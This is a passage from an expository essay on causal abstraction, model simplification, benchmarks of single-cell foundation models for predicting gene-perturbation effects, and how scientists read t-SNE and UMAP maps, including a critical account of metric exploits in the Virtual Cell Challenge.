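At the other extreme, suppose the only allowed "intervention" is to leave the system alone. Then any coarse model that reproduces the coarse data passes, whatever causal arrows it contains. A biologist with a table of RNA counts and no experiments is in this position. The test can be too easy even with some interventions. In one case from *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), a coarse model still passes with one of its causal links deleted, and so do several groupings that make no intuitive sense.

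Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, think Rubenstein and colleagues' definition is far too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities or of ω can hide a real difference between two models. They propose a series of stricter definitions, in which the coarse model must match in every situation, not just on average, and τ alone determines which coarse intervention corresponds to which detailed one. The strictest version, which they expect to be the most useful in practice, sorts the detailed variables into separate groups and makes one coarse variable from each.

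They also describe a case where coarsening works. A campaign can run either or both of two advertisements to 99 voters, who fall into three groups. Members of a group respond to the advertisements in the same way, so a model can replace the 99 votes with three group totals and still predict correctly what each advertisement does. But the model cannot represent an intervention that changes only one voter's vote. Similarly, the average of a cluster of cells may be enough to predict the effect of a drug that reaches every cell, but not the effect of changing one cell.

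Coarse variables are easiest to read as parts of a mechanism when each corresponds to a separate group of parts. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of coarse variables that pass a strict form of the test without dividing the detailed variables into such groups.

### When nearly right is enough

Scientists rarely find a coarse model that passes exactly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) measure how far a model is from passing. They compare the results of the two routes for every allowed intervention in every situation and take the largest difference, α, which is 0 when the coarse model is exact.

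For the two diets that each raise the total by 10, the best single prediction is a rise in risk of 5 points, halfway between +20 and −10. It is off by 15 points for either diet, and α is 15. A doctor relying on it would not know whether to recommend the diet. If HDL instead raised risk by 1.8 points per unit, the diets would raise risk by 20 and 18 points. A prediction of 19 would then be off by only 1, and few people would measure the two kinds separately.

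The worst case can be too strict a standard. Setting a room's thermostat to 70°F could in principle leave one corner very hot and the rest freezing, but a heater with a fan almost never does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore also let modellers weight each detailed intervention by its likelihood. Suppose nine in ten diets that raise total cholesterol by 10 do so through LDL. A prediction of +20 is then right nine times out of ten and wrong by 30 the tenth time, for an average error of 3 points. A health ministry may accept that average, but a patient whose prediction is off by 30 may not. For such cases, Beckers and colleagues offer another version, which counts how often the error exceeds some limit.

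These weights come from knowledge of how people carry out the intervention, so they can go out of date. A new class of drug could make the tenth case the usual one without any change in the biology.

### Grouping states by their effects

The cholesterol example starts with a coarse variable and then tests it. Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona instead developed causal feature learning, a method that builds coarse variables to pass the test. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) introduced the method for images, to find which feature of the pixels causes a behaviour.

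The method puts two states of the cause, x₁ and x₂, in the same group if

P(y | man(x₁)) = P(y | man(x₂))

for every outcome y, where man(x) means that someone sets the cause to x. It groups outcomes too, putting two together if they are equally likely whatever anyone does to the cause. Applied to the invented risks above, it would put together a person with 100 units of LDL and 50 of HDL and a person with 110 and 70, since 2 × LDL − HDL is 150 for both. Their totals are 150 and 180.

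Human colour vision groups lights in much the same way. Eckmann and Tlusty point out that a mixture of three primary lights can match any colour we see, because the retina has three kinds of colour receptor. A pure yellow light and the right mixture of red and green therefore belong in one group as causes of what a person sees, although a prism would split only the mixture.

Testing each of thousands of states by experiment would be impractical. Chalupka and his colleagues proved that one can usually start with observations alone, grouping states that are followed by the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Apart from rare mathematical coincidences, states in the same group also have the same effects, even if a hidden common cause distorts the data. If 10,000 states fall into six groups, six experiments are enough to find out which groups should be merged.

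Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning*, tried this on the Pacific climate. The eastern Pacific near the equator is unusually warm during an El Niño and unusually cold during a La Niña. The researchers treated wind as the cause and sea temperature as the effect, because climate scientists think wind drives the temperature. Their data, from 1979 to 2014, consisted of 13,140 maps of west-to-east wind averaged over a week and as many maps of sea temperature, each with 495 values. The program had no information about when an El Niño had happened. The researchers had it sort the wind maps into four groups and the temperature maps into four groups.

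Two of the four temperature groups turned out to be El Niño and La Niña. An El Niño counts as at least mild when a certain region of the ocean is more than 0.5°C above normal for the season, and as strong above 1.5°C. About 75 per cent of the maps in the El Niño group passed the mild threshold and 25 per cent the strong one. In the La Niña group, 85 per cent of the maps were more than 0.5°C below normal and 50 per cent were more than 1.5°C below. Ordinary clustering did not find El Niño, either from the temperature maps alone or from the wind and temperature maps together.

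A toy example in the same study shows why the two methods differ. The points form two clear clusters along x and two along y, but x has no influence on y. A clustering algorithm finds the clusters, while causal feature learning finds a single group because a point's x cluster makes no difference to y. Similarly, two clusters of blood cells could have a wide gap between them but respond the same way to every drug a doctor might give.

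The El Niño result is impressive because the method found a category that climate scientists had already named. But it is not yet a causal result, because all the data were observational and, under the theorem, observational groups can contain distinctions that make no causal difference. Nobody can set the winds over the Pacific, so the researchers suggest checking with climate simulations. They also concede that exactly equal effects would almost never occur in nature, so any real grouping has to tolerate some difference, and someone must decide how much.

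### Whose purposes decide?

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, think the choice of which details to drop should depend on what the user wants. They invent the following chances of dying at different ages.

| | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 2.6% | 25% | 69.8% | 2.6% |
| Smokes another brand | 2.4% | 25% | 70.2% | 2.4% |
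| Does not smoke | 0.1% | 5% | 94.8% | 0.1% |

Strict causal feature learning gives two results that are absurd for anyone deciding whether to smoke. It keeps the two kinds of smoker apart because their chances differ, though only by a fraction of a percentage point. It also merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or later, because the two are equally likely in each row.

Kinney and Watson ask the user to put a value on every combination of smoking habit and age at death. They then group outcomes that the user values equally, and divide the options into those with the highest expected value and the rest. With their invented values, not smoking has an expected value of 1,947, Marlboro 1,772 and other brands 1,729. The method therefore groups Marlboro smokers with smokers of other brands, but keeps early and late death separate.

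Their criticism of the strict method is right, but their replacement discards too much detail. It groups together every option except the best, however much worse some are than others. If the table had a fourth row for people who drink poison, they would be in the same group as the smokers. This would not help someone who is going to smoke anyway and wants to know what to avoid.

Beckers and Halpern agree that which differences are inessential depends partly on the application. A cardiologist and a specialist in the disease that HDL causes need different coarse variables because they care about different outcomes. But the groups are not arbitrary. Once each has specified an outcome and an acceptable error, the biology determines which states belong together, and either of them can be wrong about it.

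### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Biologists also build models by hand, writing an equation for each reaction in a cell, and these models can have dozens of constants that nobody has measured. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) reviews evidence that the predictions of such models usually depend strongly on a few "stiff" combinations of the constants and hardly at all on the other combinations, which are called "sloppy".

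Their simplest example is a mixture of decaying substances. For two of them, starting with one unit of each, the amount left after t hours is

y = e^(−at) + e^(−bt)

where a and b are the decay rates. After six minutes, rates of 1 and 3 leave 1.646 units, while rates of 1.9 and 2.1 leave 1.638. The difference between the two rates has changed a great deal and the result has barely moved, because the sum of the rates is still 4. Rates of 2 and 4, whose sum is 6, leave 1.489. So early measurements determine the sum well and the difference very badly. After an hour, however, the first two pairs leave 0.418 and 0.272 units, and the difference matters too. A combination is sloppy only for particular measurements, just as total cholesterol is a good variable only for particular interventions.

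For larger models, researchers calculate how much each prediction yᵢ changes when each constant θ changes, and collect the results in the Fisher information matrix:

g_μν = Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂θ_μ)(∂yᵢ/∂θ_ν)

The eigenvectors of the sensitivity matrix are combinations of the model's constants, and each eigenvalue shows how strongly the data respond to its combination. In 17 models from systems biology, the eigenvalues were spread over many orders of magnitude, and from largest to smallest, each was lower than the one before by roughly the same factor. This leaves no natural cutoff, so how many combinations to keep depends on how precise the predictions have to be.

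Transtrum and colleagues use this to shorten a model. A program finds the combination that matters least and pushes it to an extreme, usually zero or infinity, where the equations become simpler. It then refits the simpler model to the behaviour of the original and repeats the process. One term in a cell-signalling model, for instance, had the form

k[A][B] / (K + [A])

where [A] and [B] are the concentrations of two enzymes. If k and K both become very large while their ratio stays the same, the term turns into (k/K)[A][B], and one constant replaces two. With K at 100 and [A] at 1, the shortcut is off by only 1 per cent.

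The full model described how a cell responds to epidermal growth factor, a protein that stimulates growth. It had 48 parameters and 29 differential equations. The reduced model has 12 parameters and 6 equations, fits the same data and makes the same predictions. One of the 12 parameters is a product of four of the original constants divided by a product of three others. A biologist can see from this that a drug that halves any of the four will halve the parameter, and a drug that halves any of the three will double it. Total cholesterol loses this kind of information because it counts a unit of LDL and a unit of HDL equally.

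The reduced model is reliable only where the shortcuts hold. In the example, a treatment that raised [A] from 1 to 100 would make the simplified term twice as large as it should be. The reduction also preserves the original model's behaviour whether or not that model was right about the cell. Transtrum and colleagues accept that a model can be wrong in many details and still predict well, because the details it gets wrong are sloppy. Good predictions from such a model are therefore poor evidence for any particular constant or reaction in it.

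It is an open question why so few combinations matter. Transtrum and colleagues suggest that evolution may favour it. Cyanobacteria, for example, keep a 24-hour rhythm across a temperature range over which their reaction rates should double, which is easier if only a few combinations need adjusting. They also suggest that scientists may choose to study the systems in which human brains can see a pattern.

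### Simplifying data and simplifying a model

*Effective theory building and manifold learning* (Freeborn, 2025) argues that simplifying data, as a map of cells does, is more similar than it looks to simplifying a model, as the shorter signalling model does. Manifold learning, which includes methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, assumes that high-dimensional data lie near a surface with few dimensions and tries to find it. Each set of values for the constants in a scientific model also gives a point in the space of possible measurements, so all the possible sets together form a surface. Reducing the model means moving to a smaller part of that surface that still lies near the data. Both procedures work only if the data contain a lot of redundancy.

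According to Freeborn, model reduction requires the researcher to already have a model, while manifold learning needs only data. Model reduction also keeps that model's stiff parameter combinations, even if another surface with equally few dimensions would fit the data better. He considers this restriction partly an advantage, because manifold learning can overfit, whereas a reduced model can only be a limiting case of the original.

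He also holds that the prior model serves only to identify the stiff combinations. This seems to understate its role, because the prior model also gives each constant a meaning, which is how a biologist knows which constants a drug will change. Transtrum and colleagues make this point when they complain that many automatic methods produce black boxes, even though mutations and drugs act on individual genes and proteins.

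One of Freeborn's examples shows what else the prior model contributes. Two identical pendulums hang side by side, joined by a string, and someone sets only the first one swinging. Its position is

x = d cos((ω₂ − ω₁)t/2) cos((ω₁ + ω₂)t/2)

where d is how far it starts from rest and ω₁ and ω₂ are the two natural frequencies of the pair. If these are 3.0 and 3.2 radians per second, the first cosine is still 0.995 after one second. Dropping it leaves a single pendulum swinging steadily, which fits the early data almost perfectly. But after about 16 seconds the first cosine reaches zero, and the first pendulum stops because all its motion has passed to the second. Someone who simplified the formula can work out in advance when the dropped term will matter. Someone who fitted the same steady swing to one second of measurements has no reason to expect the stop. A biologist with a table of RNA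 counts rarely has a formula to simplify, so the usual way to learn what a dropped detail does is to perturb the cells.

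## Predicting the effects of gene perturbations

Biologists can now perturb thousands of genes in one experiment, so they can directly test whether a machine-learning model of cells captures how genes depend on one another. The model has to predict how switching one gene off or on will change the activity of every other gene. A model that captures only which genes are active together will often fail.

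### The experiment

Biologists usually measure the effects of gene perturbations with Perturb-seq, which combines the gene-targeting tool CRISPR with single-cell RNA sequencing. They give each cell a short guide RNA that leads an engineered protein to one gene. The protein reduces how much RNA the cell copies from that gene in CRISPR interference and increases the amount in CRISPR activation. Some cells get two guides, and control cells get a guide that targets nothing. The sequencer reads the guide along with the rest of the cell's RNA, so a single dish can hold many perturbations. Analysts then average the RNA measurements of cells that share a guide and compare them with the controls.

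*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* used two such screens, each with over 170,000 cells, that covered 1,543 and 1,092 perturbations. But 20,000 genes make about 200 million pairs, and a perturbation's effects can differ between cell types, so nobody will ever measure more than a small fraction of the possibilities.

### Foundation models of cells

A foundation model is a large neural network trained once on a broad collection of data and then adapted to particular tasks. For cells, the data are usually an atlas of RNA profiles, mostly from unperturbed cells. According to *PertReason* (2026), the model scGPT learned from over 33 million cells. Training typically hides the activity of some genes in a cell and adjusts the network until it can predict that activity from the other genes.

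Engineers can predict the effects of a perturbation by setting a gene's activity to zero in the network's input and seeing how the output for the other genes changes. More often, they continue training the network on Perturb-seq data, which is called fine-tuning. The network receives a control cell's profile and an indication of which gene was silenced, and learns to produce the profile measured in the experiment. Engineers then test it on a gene whose silencing was not in the training data. If the network learned from the atlas that this gene works closely with one in the fine-tuning data, it should be able to use that gene's measured effect to predict the new one's.

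### Seven networks against simple arithmetic

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested this on five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other neural networks, CPA and GEARS. GEARS uses a graph of genes with related functions. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for the task, so the researchers attached a linear step that turns their output into gene activity.

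The first test used leukaemia cells of the line K562, in which biologists had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs. The networks trained on all the single activations and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits. They compared the networks with two baselines, neither of which uses any data on pairs. The first predicts no change from the controls. The second adds up the two single effects:

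ŷ = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

where each y is a list of the logged activity of every gene. If some gene stands at 2.0 in the controls, 3.0 when A is active and 2.5 when B is, the additive baseline predicts 3.5 for the pair.

All seven networks had a substantially larger error than simple addition, measured as the distance between the predicted and observed profiles, √Σ(ŷ − y)², over the 1,000 genes most active in the controls. They also did worse on the Pearson delta, the correlation between the predicted and observed *changes* from the controls. Unlike the distance, this correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the predicted changes, so tripling every one of them leaves the score the same.

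Addition can't predict interactions, in which two genes together do something that neither does alone. The full data contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, about 4 per cent. None of the networks found them better than the no-change baseline did. Predicting no change amounts to predicting that the two effects cancel, which is roughly right where one activation weakens the other. The networks also mostly predicted weakening. They rarely predicted that two activations would strengthen each other, and correct predictions of this kind were even rarer.

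For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction for every perturbation. Two haemoglobin genes kept appearing among the top predicted interactions because most of the models predicted almost no change in their expression, although the single activations strongly affected it.

The second test concerned single genes that the models had never seen perturbed, in three CRISPR interference screens of two cell lines, K562 and RPE1. Ahlmann-Eltze and his colleagues used a linear model as a baseline:

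Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y has a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. G holds ten numbers for each measured gene and P holds ten for each perturbed gene, all from a principal component analysis of the training data. W is a fitted ten-by-ten matrix, and b holds each measured gene's average over the training perturbations. An even simpler baseline predicts b for every perturbation. No network consistently beat either baseline.

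The researchers then replaced G in the linear model with the descriptions of genes that scGPT and scFoundation had learned from their atlases. This beat the average but did not consistently beat the linear model fitted without atlas data, so the atlases added little. Data from interventions helped more, as a linear model whose P came from perturbations of the *other* cell line consistently beat everything else.

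The test is limited to four data sets, all from cell lines, and the researchers did not remove perturbations that may have failed to work. But they asked the models' developers to check the code for the test, and they even gave UCE and scBERT the true values for the perturbed genes.

### Why the average does so well

Earlier papers reported better results partly because they used weaker baselines. The GEARS paper, for example, compared its model with a prediction of no change and with a gene network inferred from data, but not with the average over perturbed cells. *Systema* tested that average on ten data sets and found that it performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT.

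Predicting the average works because many perturbations have similar effects. For instance, silencing any of several essential genes may slow a cell's growth, and slower growth alone changes the expression of many other genes. Suppose that half of the variance in a perturbation's effects comes from a response common to all perturbations and half is specific to the silenced gene. A program that always predicts the common response then has a Pearson delta of √0.5, or about 0.71, without using the identity of the silenced gene.

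Correlating whole predicted and measured profiles is a much worse test than correlating the changes. If activity levels have a variance of 1 across genes and a perturbation adds changes with a variance of 0.01, predicting no change gives a correlation of 0.995. *The Delta Gap* (2026) accordingly argues that predicting responses is far harder than whole-profile correlations imply.

### Good at types, poor at interventions

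According to *Beyond Independent Genes* (2026), models such as scGPT capture rich patterns of co-expression, which help them label cells and correct for differences between batches. Labelling requires little more than these patterns, because a B cell differs from a T cell in the expression of hundreds of genes. A network that has learned which genes are expressed together can therefore identify a cell's type even if many of its expression values are missing.

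The same tendency can make a network's predictions about interventions wrong. CD19 is a gene that B cells use and most other blood cells don't. If CD19 is set to zero in a B cell's profile, a network trained to complete profiles may shift the rest of the profile towards other cell types, because most such zeros in its training data come from them. A real B cell that loses CD19 is still a B cell, but atlases of undisturbed cells contain few cases that would correct the mistake. This explanation also fits the finding that Geneformer's internal features rarely matched the known targets of a silenced regulator.

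*Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) treats the two abilities as separate for this reason. It found only modest correlations between predicted and observed changes for every model, with the lowest scores on the largest Replogle screen. In other recent benchmarks, foundation models do better than simple baselines on some measures, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out".

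### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, opened a public competition in 2025. It silenced 300 genes across 300,000 human embryonic stem cells, measured the cells, released part of the data for training and kept the rest for the test. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that over 1,200 teams took part and that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines across all three measures. Almost all models did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error, the average size of the error per gene. The winning team, from BioMap Research, gave its neural network statistical features such as how often each gene had changed in the training data.

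The other two measures caused most of the argument. The perturbation discrimination score checks whether a predicted change p lies closer to the true change t for the same silenced gene than to the changes for other genes, using the distance Σ|p − t| over all genes. A team can exploit this by multiplying its predictions by a large number c. Once c·|p| exceeds |t| for every gene, the distance becomes

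c Σ|p| − Σ sign(p)·t

The first sum is the same for every candidate t, so the ranking depends only on whether the predicted directions are right. Without the multiplication, cautious predictions score worse, because when p is close to zero, the distance is close to Σ|t| and the weakest perturbation comes out nearest whatever the prediction. Exaggerating the predictions therefore improved this score. It made the absolute error much worse, but the rules did not penalise scores below the baseline on that measure.

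The differential expression score, which compares the lists of genes that change significantly, had a cruder weakness. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, by the entrant claudiachu99, describes teams that submitted control cells as raw counts and perturbed cells as logarithms. A gene with a count of 20 in both then has a value of 20 in the control cells and about 3 in the perturbed cells, so nearly every gene seems to have changed. According to *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025), such transformations sometimes gave random data a higher score than the top models.

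Success in one kind of cell may also not carry over to others. *Can We Trust In-Distribution Success?* (2026) took models that did well on the stem cells and tested them on K562 and RPE1 cells, where they failed.

### The 2026 competition

For the second round, Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced a harder task and a panel of six measures. Teams had to predict responses in six cell lines without seeing any perturbed cells from those lines. According to *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026), by an entrant, teams received 18,400 control cells and a list of 300 genes for each line, and returned 400 predicted cells for each gene.

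The fullest account of the results is DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), in Chinese. The sequencing company Illumina won with a combined score of 0.4399, ahead of two independent researchers with 0.3348 and the drug company Xaira with 0.3263. All the leading teams whose methods are known started from measured effects of the same knockdowns in other cells and adjusted them to the new line. They could do this because public screens of K562 cells already covered 277 of the 300 genes, and screens of two other lines covered 298. Even Xaira combined the output of its foundation model, which was trained on over 37 million cells, with such measurements. Ahlmann-Eltze's linear model won with the same strategy.

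More perturbation data helped. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 disease-related cell lines. The runners-up had no laboratory or pretrained model, but they converted 222 public data sets to a common format.

Arc analyzed the ten best models in the validation round. When the same gene is silenced in different cell lines, the measured responses have a similarity of 0.55, but the responses the models predicted had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. The models had learned much more about what the lines share than about how they differ. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said that current models do not yet add much to a measurement from another cell line.

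The models also predicted too many changes. A knockdown significantly changed 22 to 44 genes in the real experiments, while Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. Some of this excess may arise if the generated cells vary less than real ones. Suppose a gene's mean expression differs by 0.2 standard deviations between 400 control cells and 400 perturbed cells. The t-value is 2.8, which is not significant when 18,000 genes are tested. If the generated cells have half the standard deviation of real ones, the same shift gives a significant t-value of 5.7.

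### A model that beats the average

On 1 December 2026, Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania presented CellGemma, a model whose predictions are clearly better than simply predicting the average response. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026, *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*) trained it on 564 million cell profiles and fine-tuned it on 15,905 perturbations, including drugs, immune signals and silenced genes. CellGemma learns only how each response differs from the average, so reproducing the average does not improve its training score.

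Models are scored by the correlation between predicted and observed differential expression, as a share of the best score that experimental noise allows. Across 32 test settings, CellGemma reached 49 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for predicting the average response and 31 per cent for the best published model with similarly broad coverage. So a learned model can now predict part of what is specific to a perturbation, although it still misses about half of the achievable signal. The eight methods it was compared with did not include a linear model using perturbation data from another cell line, which would have been the most interesting comparison.

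Wang and colleagues also used the model to choose experiments. They wanted to raise the amount of the protein GPNMB on thyroid cancer cells, because engineered immune cells (CAR T cells) can find and kill cells that carry it. CellGemma ranked 15,000 compounds. In laboratory tests of compounds absent from its training and evaluation data, some raised GPNMB and made the killing more effective, though the effects varied between cell lines. *How did we get a regression model to the top*, by Turbine, a company that entered the 2025 challenge, had argued for this kind of test because RNA is only a fingerprint of a cell's state, so it is better to check whether a prediction helps with the task one has.

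### What a correct prediction shows

Correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is much better evidence about dependencies than a tidy map, because intervening rules out hidden common causes. How much credit the model deserves depends on the data it already had. If a team correctly predicts the effect of silencing a gene in a new cell line by copying the effect from K562 cells, the two lines share a dependency, but it was already known from the K562 experiment. Correct predictions of an effect that occurs in only one cell line, or of two genes that strengthen each other's effects, would deserve much more credit. It would be hard to explain how a model got many of these right unless it had captured something about which genes act on which. In the language of causal abstraction, the model would pass the test for a wide range of interventions.

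Biologists often need to reason in the other direction, from a diseased cell to the gene responsible. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports that GEARS, scGPT and a third model built to predict effects score close to chance at identifying which perturbation caused a given change in an unfamiliar cell line.

A good prediction also doesn't come with an explanation that a person can use. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) examined STATE, a model from the Arc Institute that reached a Pearson delta of 0.704 on 20 genes per perturbation. When the input naming the perturbed gene was removed, the resulting changes in the predictions agreed well with regulatory relations. When the other genes were masked one at a time, the agreement was hardly better than that of a random network in which every gene keeps its number of links. The model evidently relies on the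 identity of the perturbed gene, but there is little sign that it traces the effect from gene to gene.

By contrast, a biologist can apply the additive baseline in her head, and she knows that it fails wherever two genes interact. It was also the most accurate method in the test on pairs, so Chirimuuta's trade-off between prediction and understanding did not arise there. The trade-off may arise with models like CellGemma, whose ranking of compounds doesn't show how any of them raises GPNMB. To find out, a biologist would have to disable the suspected intermediate genes one by one and see whether the compound still raises GPNMB.

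## Whether people learn from compressed representations

Biologists can add two gene effects in their heads, so people can clearly use the additive model. It is less clear what they learn from a map of cells or a list of clusters. Calling such a representation intelligible is a claim about its readers, and researchers can test it by checking what readers conclude from the representation.

### How scientists read the maps

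In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted 21,249 papers outside computer science, mathematics and engineering that cite a dimensionality reduction method, such as PCA or t-SNE. They also closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. In 46 of these (65 per cent), the authors compared groups of points, and in 34 they gave a meaning to whole regions or directions of the plot.

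Authors commonly treated the distance between two groups as a measure of how different they are, even on maps from methods that do not preserve such distances. Some drew axes labelled "UMAP1" and "UMAP2", or divided the plot into quadrants and treated each as a category, although the directions on a UMAP map have no fixed meaning. Others ran significance tests on the reduced data, a form of the double dipping that produces false marker genes.

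The survey does not count how many papers made each mistake, so 65 per cent is the share of papers that compared groups, not an error rate. PCA was by far the most common method, and its distances are easier to interpret. Cashman and colleagues also call it a mistake to look for clusters with PCA, because the groups may not be clusters in the original data. This is only partly right, because a PCA map can merge groups but cannot create a gap that is absent from the original data.

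Many authors used PCA plots to test whether their measurements could distinguish groups. In one physics paper, researchers measured honeys with an "electronic tongue" and took the separate groups on the plot as confirmation that the device could identify the flowers the honey came from. Cashman and colleagues point out that training a classifier may suit such questions better, because it can use all the measurements.

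Specialists in data display also misuse t-SNE and UMAP. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers from that field. t-SNE appeared in 75 and UMAP in 31. They defined misuse as choosing a method for a task it does not suit, such as judging how far apart or how dense two groups are. t-SNE had the most misuses and UMAP the highest rate. In 44 per cent of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice of method. The most common reason given for t-SNE was that it represents the data faithfully, and some authors gave this reason while using t-SNE to judge distances.

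Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or looked good, four of them without understanding what the settings do. Three chose UMAP because they feared reviewers would question anything else. Readers of the resulting papers see one plot and cannot tell how many the author discarded.

Jeon and colleagues' misuse figures depend on a coarse rule. They judged whether the method suited the task, so a paper could count as misuse even if its conclusion was true. Their two coders agreed only moderately at first (0.62, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and then settled their differences by discussion.

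### Readers tested against a known answer

People naturally see nearby objects as similar, and de Bodt and colleagues say this is why people read maps so easily. The habit works well for neighbouring dots but badly for distant clusters. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured the difference in *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*. They showed 60 people, mostly graduate students, grey scatterplots of eight data sets made with 12 dimensionality reduction methods, and asked them to draw a loop around the points that answered each question. The data sets' class labels served as the correct groups.

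The table gives the average precision, the share of points inside a reader's loop that belonged there. The last column, calculated for comparison, gives the chance that someone picking an eligible group at random would be right.

| Task | Average of 12 methods | Best method | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the groups | 69% | 89% (UMAP) | |
| Find the group a marked point belongs to | 67% | 86% (UMAP) | 21% |
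| Find the group nearest to a marked one | 32% | 44% (UMAP) | 28% |
| Find the densest group | 29% | 41% (t-SNLE, a linear relative of t-SNE) | 21% |

Readers were good at finding groups but little better than chance at judging which groups were close together. The comparison with chance is rough, because a reader who draws a loop around two merged groups gets partial credit. The scores for finding groups also somewhat overstate readers' ability, because Xia and colleagues kept only data sets whose classes at least one method could separate visibly. According to *An Examination of Grouping and Spatial Organization Tasks for High-Dimensional Data Exploration* (2020), an earlier study found that visual inspection failed to match the data's classes in more than half of cases.

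Jeon and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people judge distances between groups more accurately with PCA, but it only partly supports that claim. With PCA, readers captured more of the correct group (74 per cent of its points, against 54 per cent with UMAP), but a larger share of the points they looped was wrong. Xia and colleagues had predicted that PCA would be best at this task, and they rejected the prediction. There are good mathematical reasons to distrust distances on a UMAP map, but this experiment doesn't show that readers do well with PCA instead.

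*Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction* tested 127 participants, recruited online, on simulated data whose true shapes and gaps were known. Each data set had three clusters in four dimensions. Participants saw a map beside a "tour", a moving sequence of flat projections that shows the data from many angles without warping them, and had to say whether both displays showed the same data. In the 1,905 judgments analysed, the correct answer was always "same".

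From the least to the most separated data, the odds of a correct answer roughly tripled with UMAP but fell by more than 90 per cent with t-SNE, even though wider gaps between clusters should make the task easier. One example shows part of the reason. In it, t-SNE drew widely separated clusters close together and split one of them in two, so readers saw four clusters on the map and three in the tour. On another data set with small gaps, readers did better with t-SNE. The study used only three clusters, four dimensions and default settings, so it does not establish which method is better for cell data, but it does show that two popular methods can give people different ideas of the same data.

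Some of what readers conclude from a map has little to do with the data. Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, found that practitioners favour visually striking maps over faithful ones when choosing which to use for analysis. The bias was stronger when colours marked the labels and when people had less time to look. Maps in single-cell papers usually have coloured clusters, and most readers look at them for only a few seconds. *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization* reports five experiments in which people's judgements of how well classes were separated in the same scatterplot depended on which plots they had seen before.

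### Feeling that one understands

Research on the illusion of explanatory depth suggests that people who misread a map are often unaware of the gaps in their understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how a device works and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because trying to explain the device exposed gaps they had not noticed. The drop was much smaller for facts and for procedures, such as how to cook a dish. People notice at once when they have forgotten a capital city, but they easily mistake seeing the parts of a zip for knowing how the parts work together.

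The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett apply this to science in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). People rely on what others know, and they tend to feel that they understand something themselves when they believe that experts do. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who trust an AI tool may treat it as another expert, so its output may make them feel that they understand something they still cannot explain.

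Messeri and Crockett describe two further illusions. Scientists may believe they are exploring every hypothesis worth testing when they are exploring only the ones that suit their tools. They may also believe a tool has no standpoint, although its builders and training data give it one. All three illusions are likely to arise with maps and clusters, because analysts use them on tables that nobody can check by eye.

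The paper is an argument from earlier psychology and contains no experiment on scientists. Other researchers have tested parts of it:

- **Explanatory depth.** Michael Chromik and colleagues had tested something close to this in 2021. They gave people without technical training the attribution scores behind a model's individual predictions. Participants felt that they understood the model, and this feeling weakened once the researchers examined them on it. The two studies had 40 and 107 participants.
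- **Overconfidence.** Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems with an AI assistant. They scored about three points higher than people normally do without one, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points.
- **Narrowing.** Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million research papers and found that the adoption of AI went with a range of topics nearly 5 per cent narrower, although the scientists who used it published more and received more citations.

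Chromik's result is closest to the case of cell maps, because attribution scores also simplify something too complicated to read. Fernandes measured confidence in answers, not confidence in understanding. Hao's figures show narrowing but don't establish an illusion, because the study did not ask the scientists whether they thought they were covering everything. None of the three studies asked scientists to explain a compressed version of their own data, which would be the direct test.

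### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn something new from a neural network's internal representations comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered the game by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in the program that human players lack.

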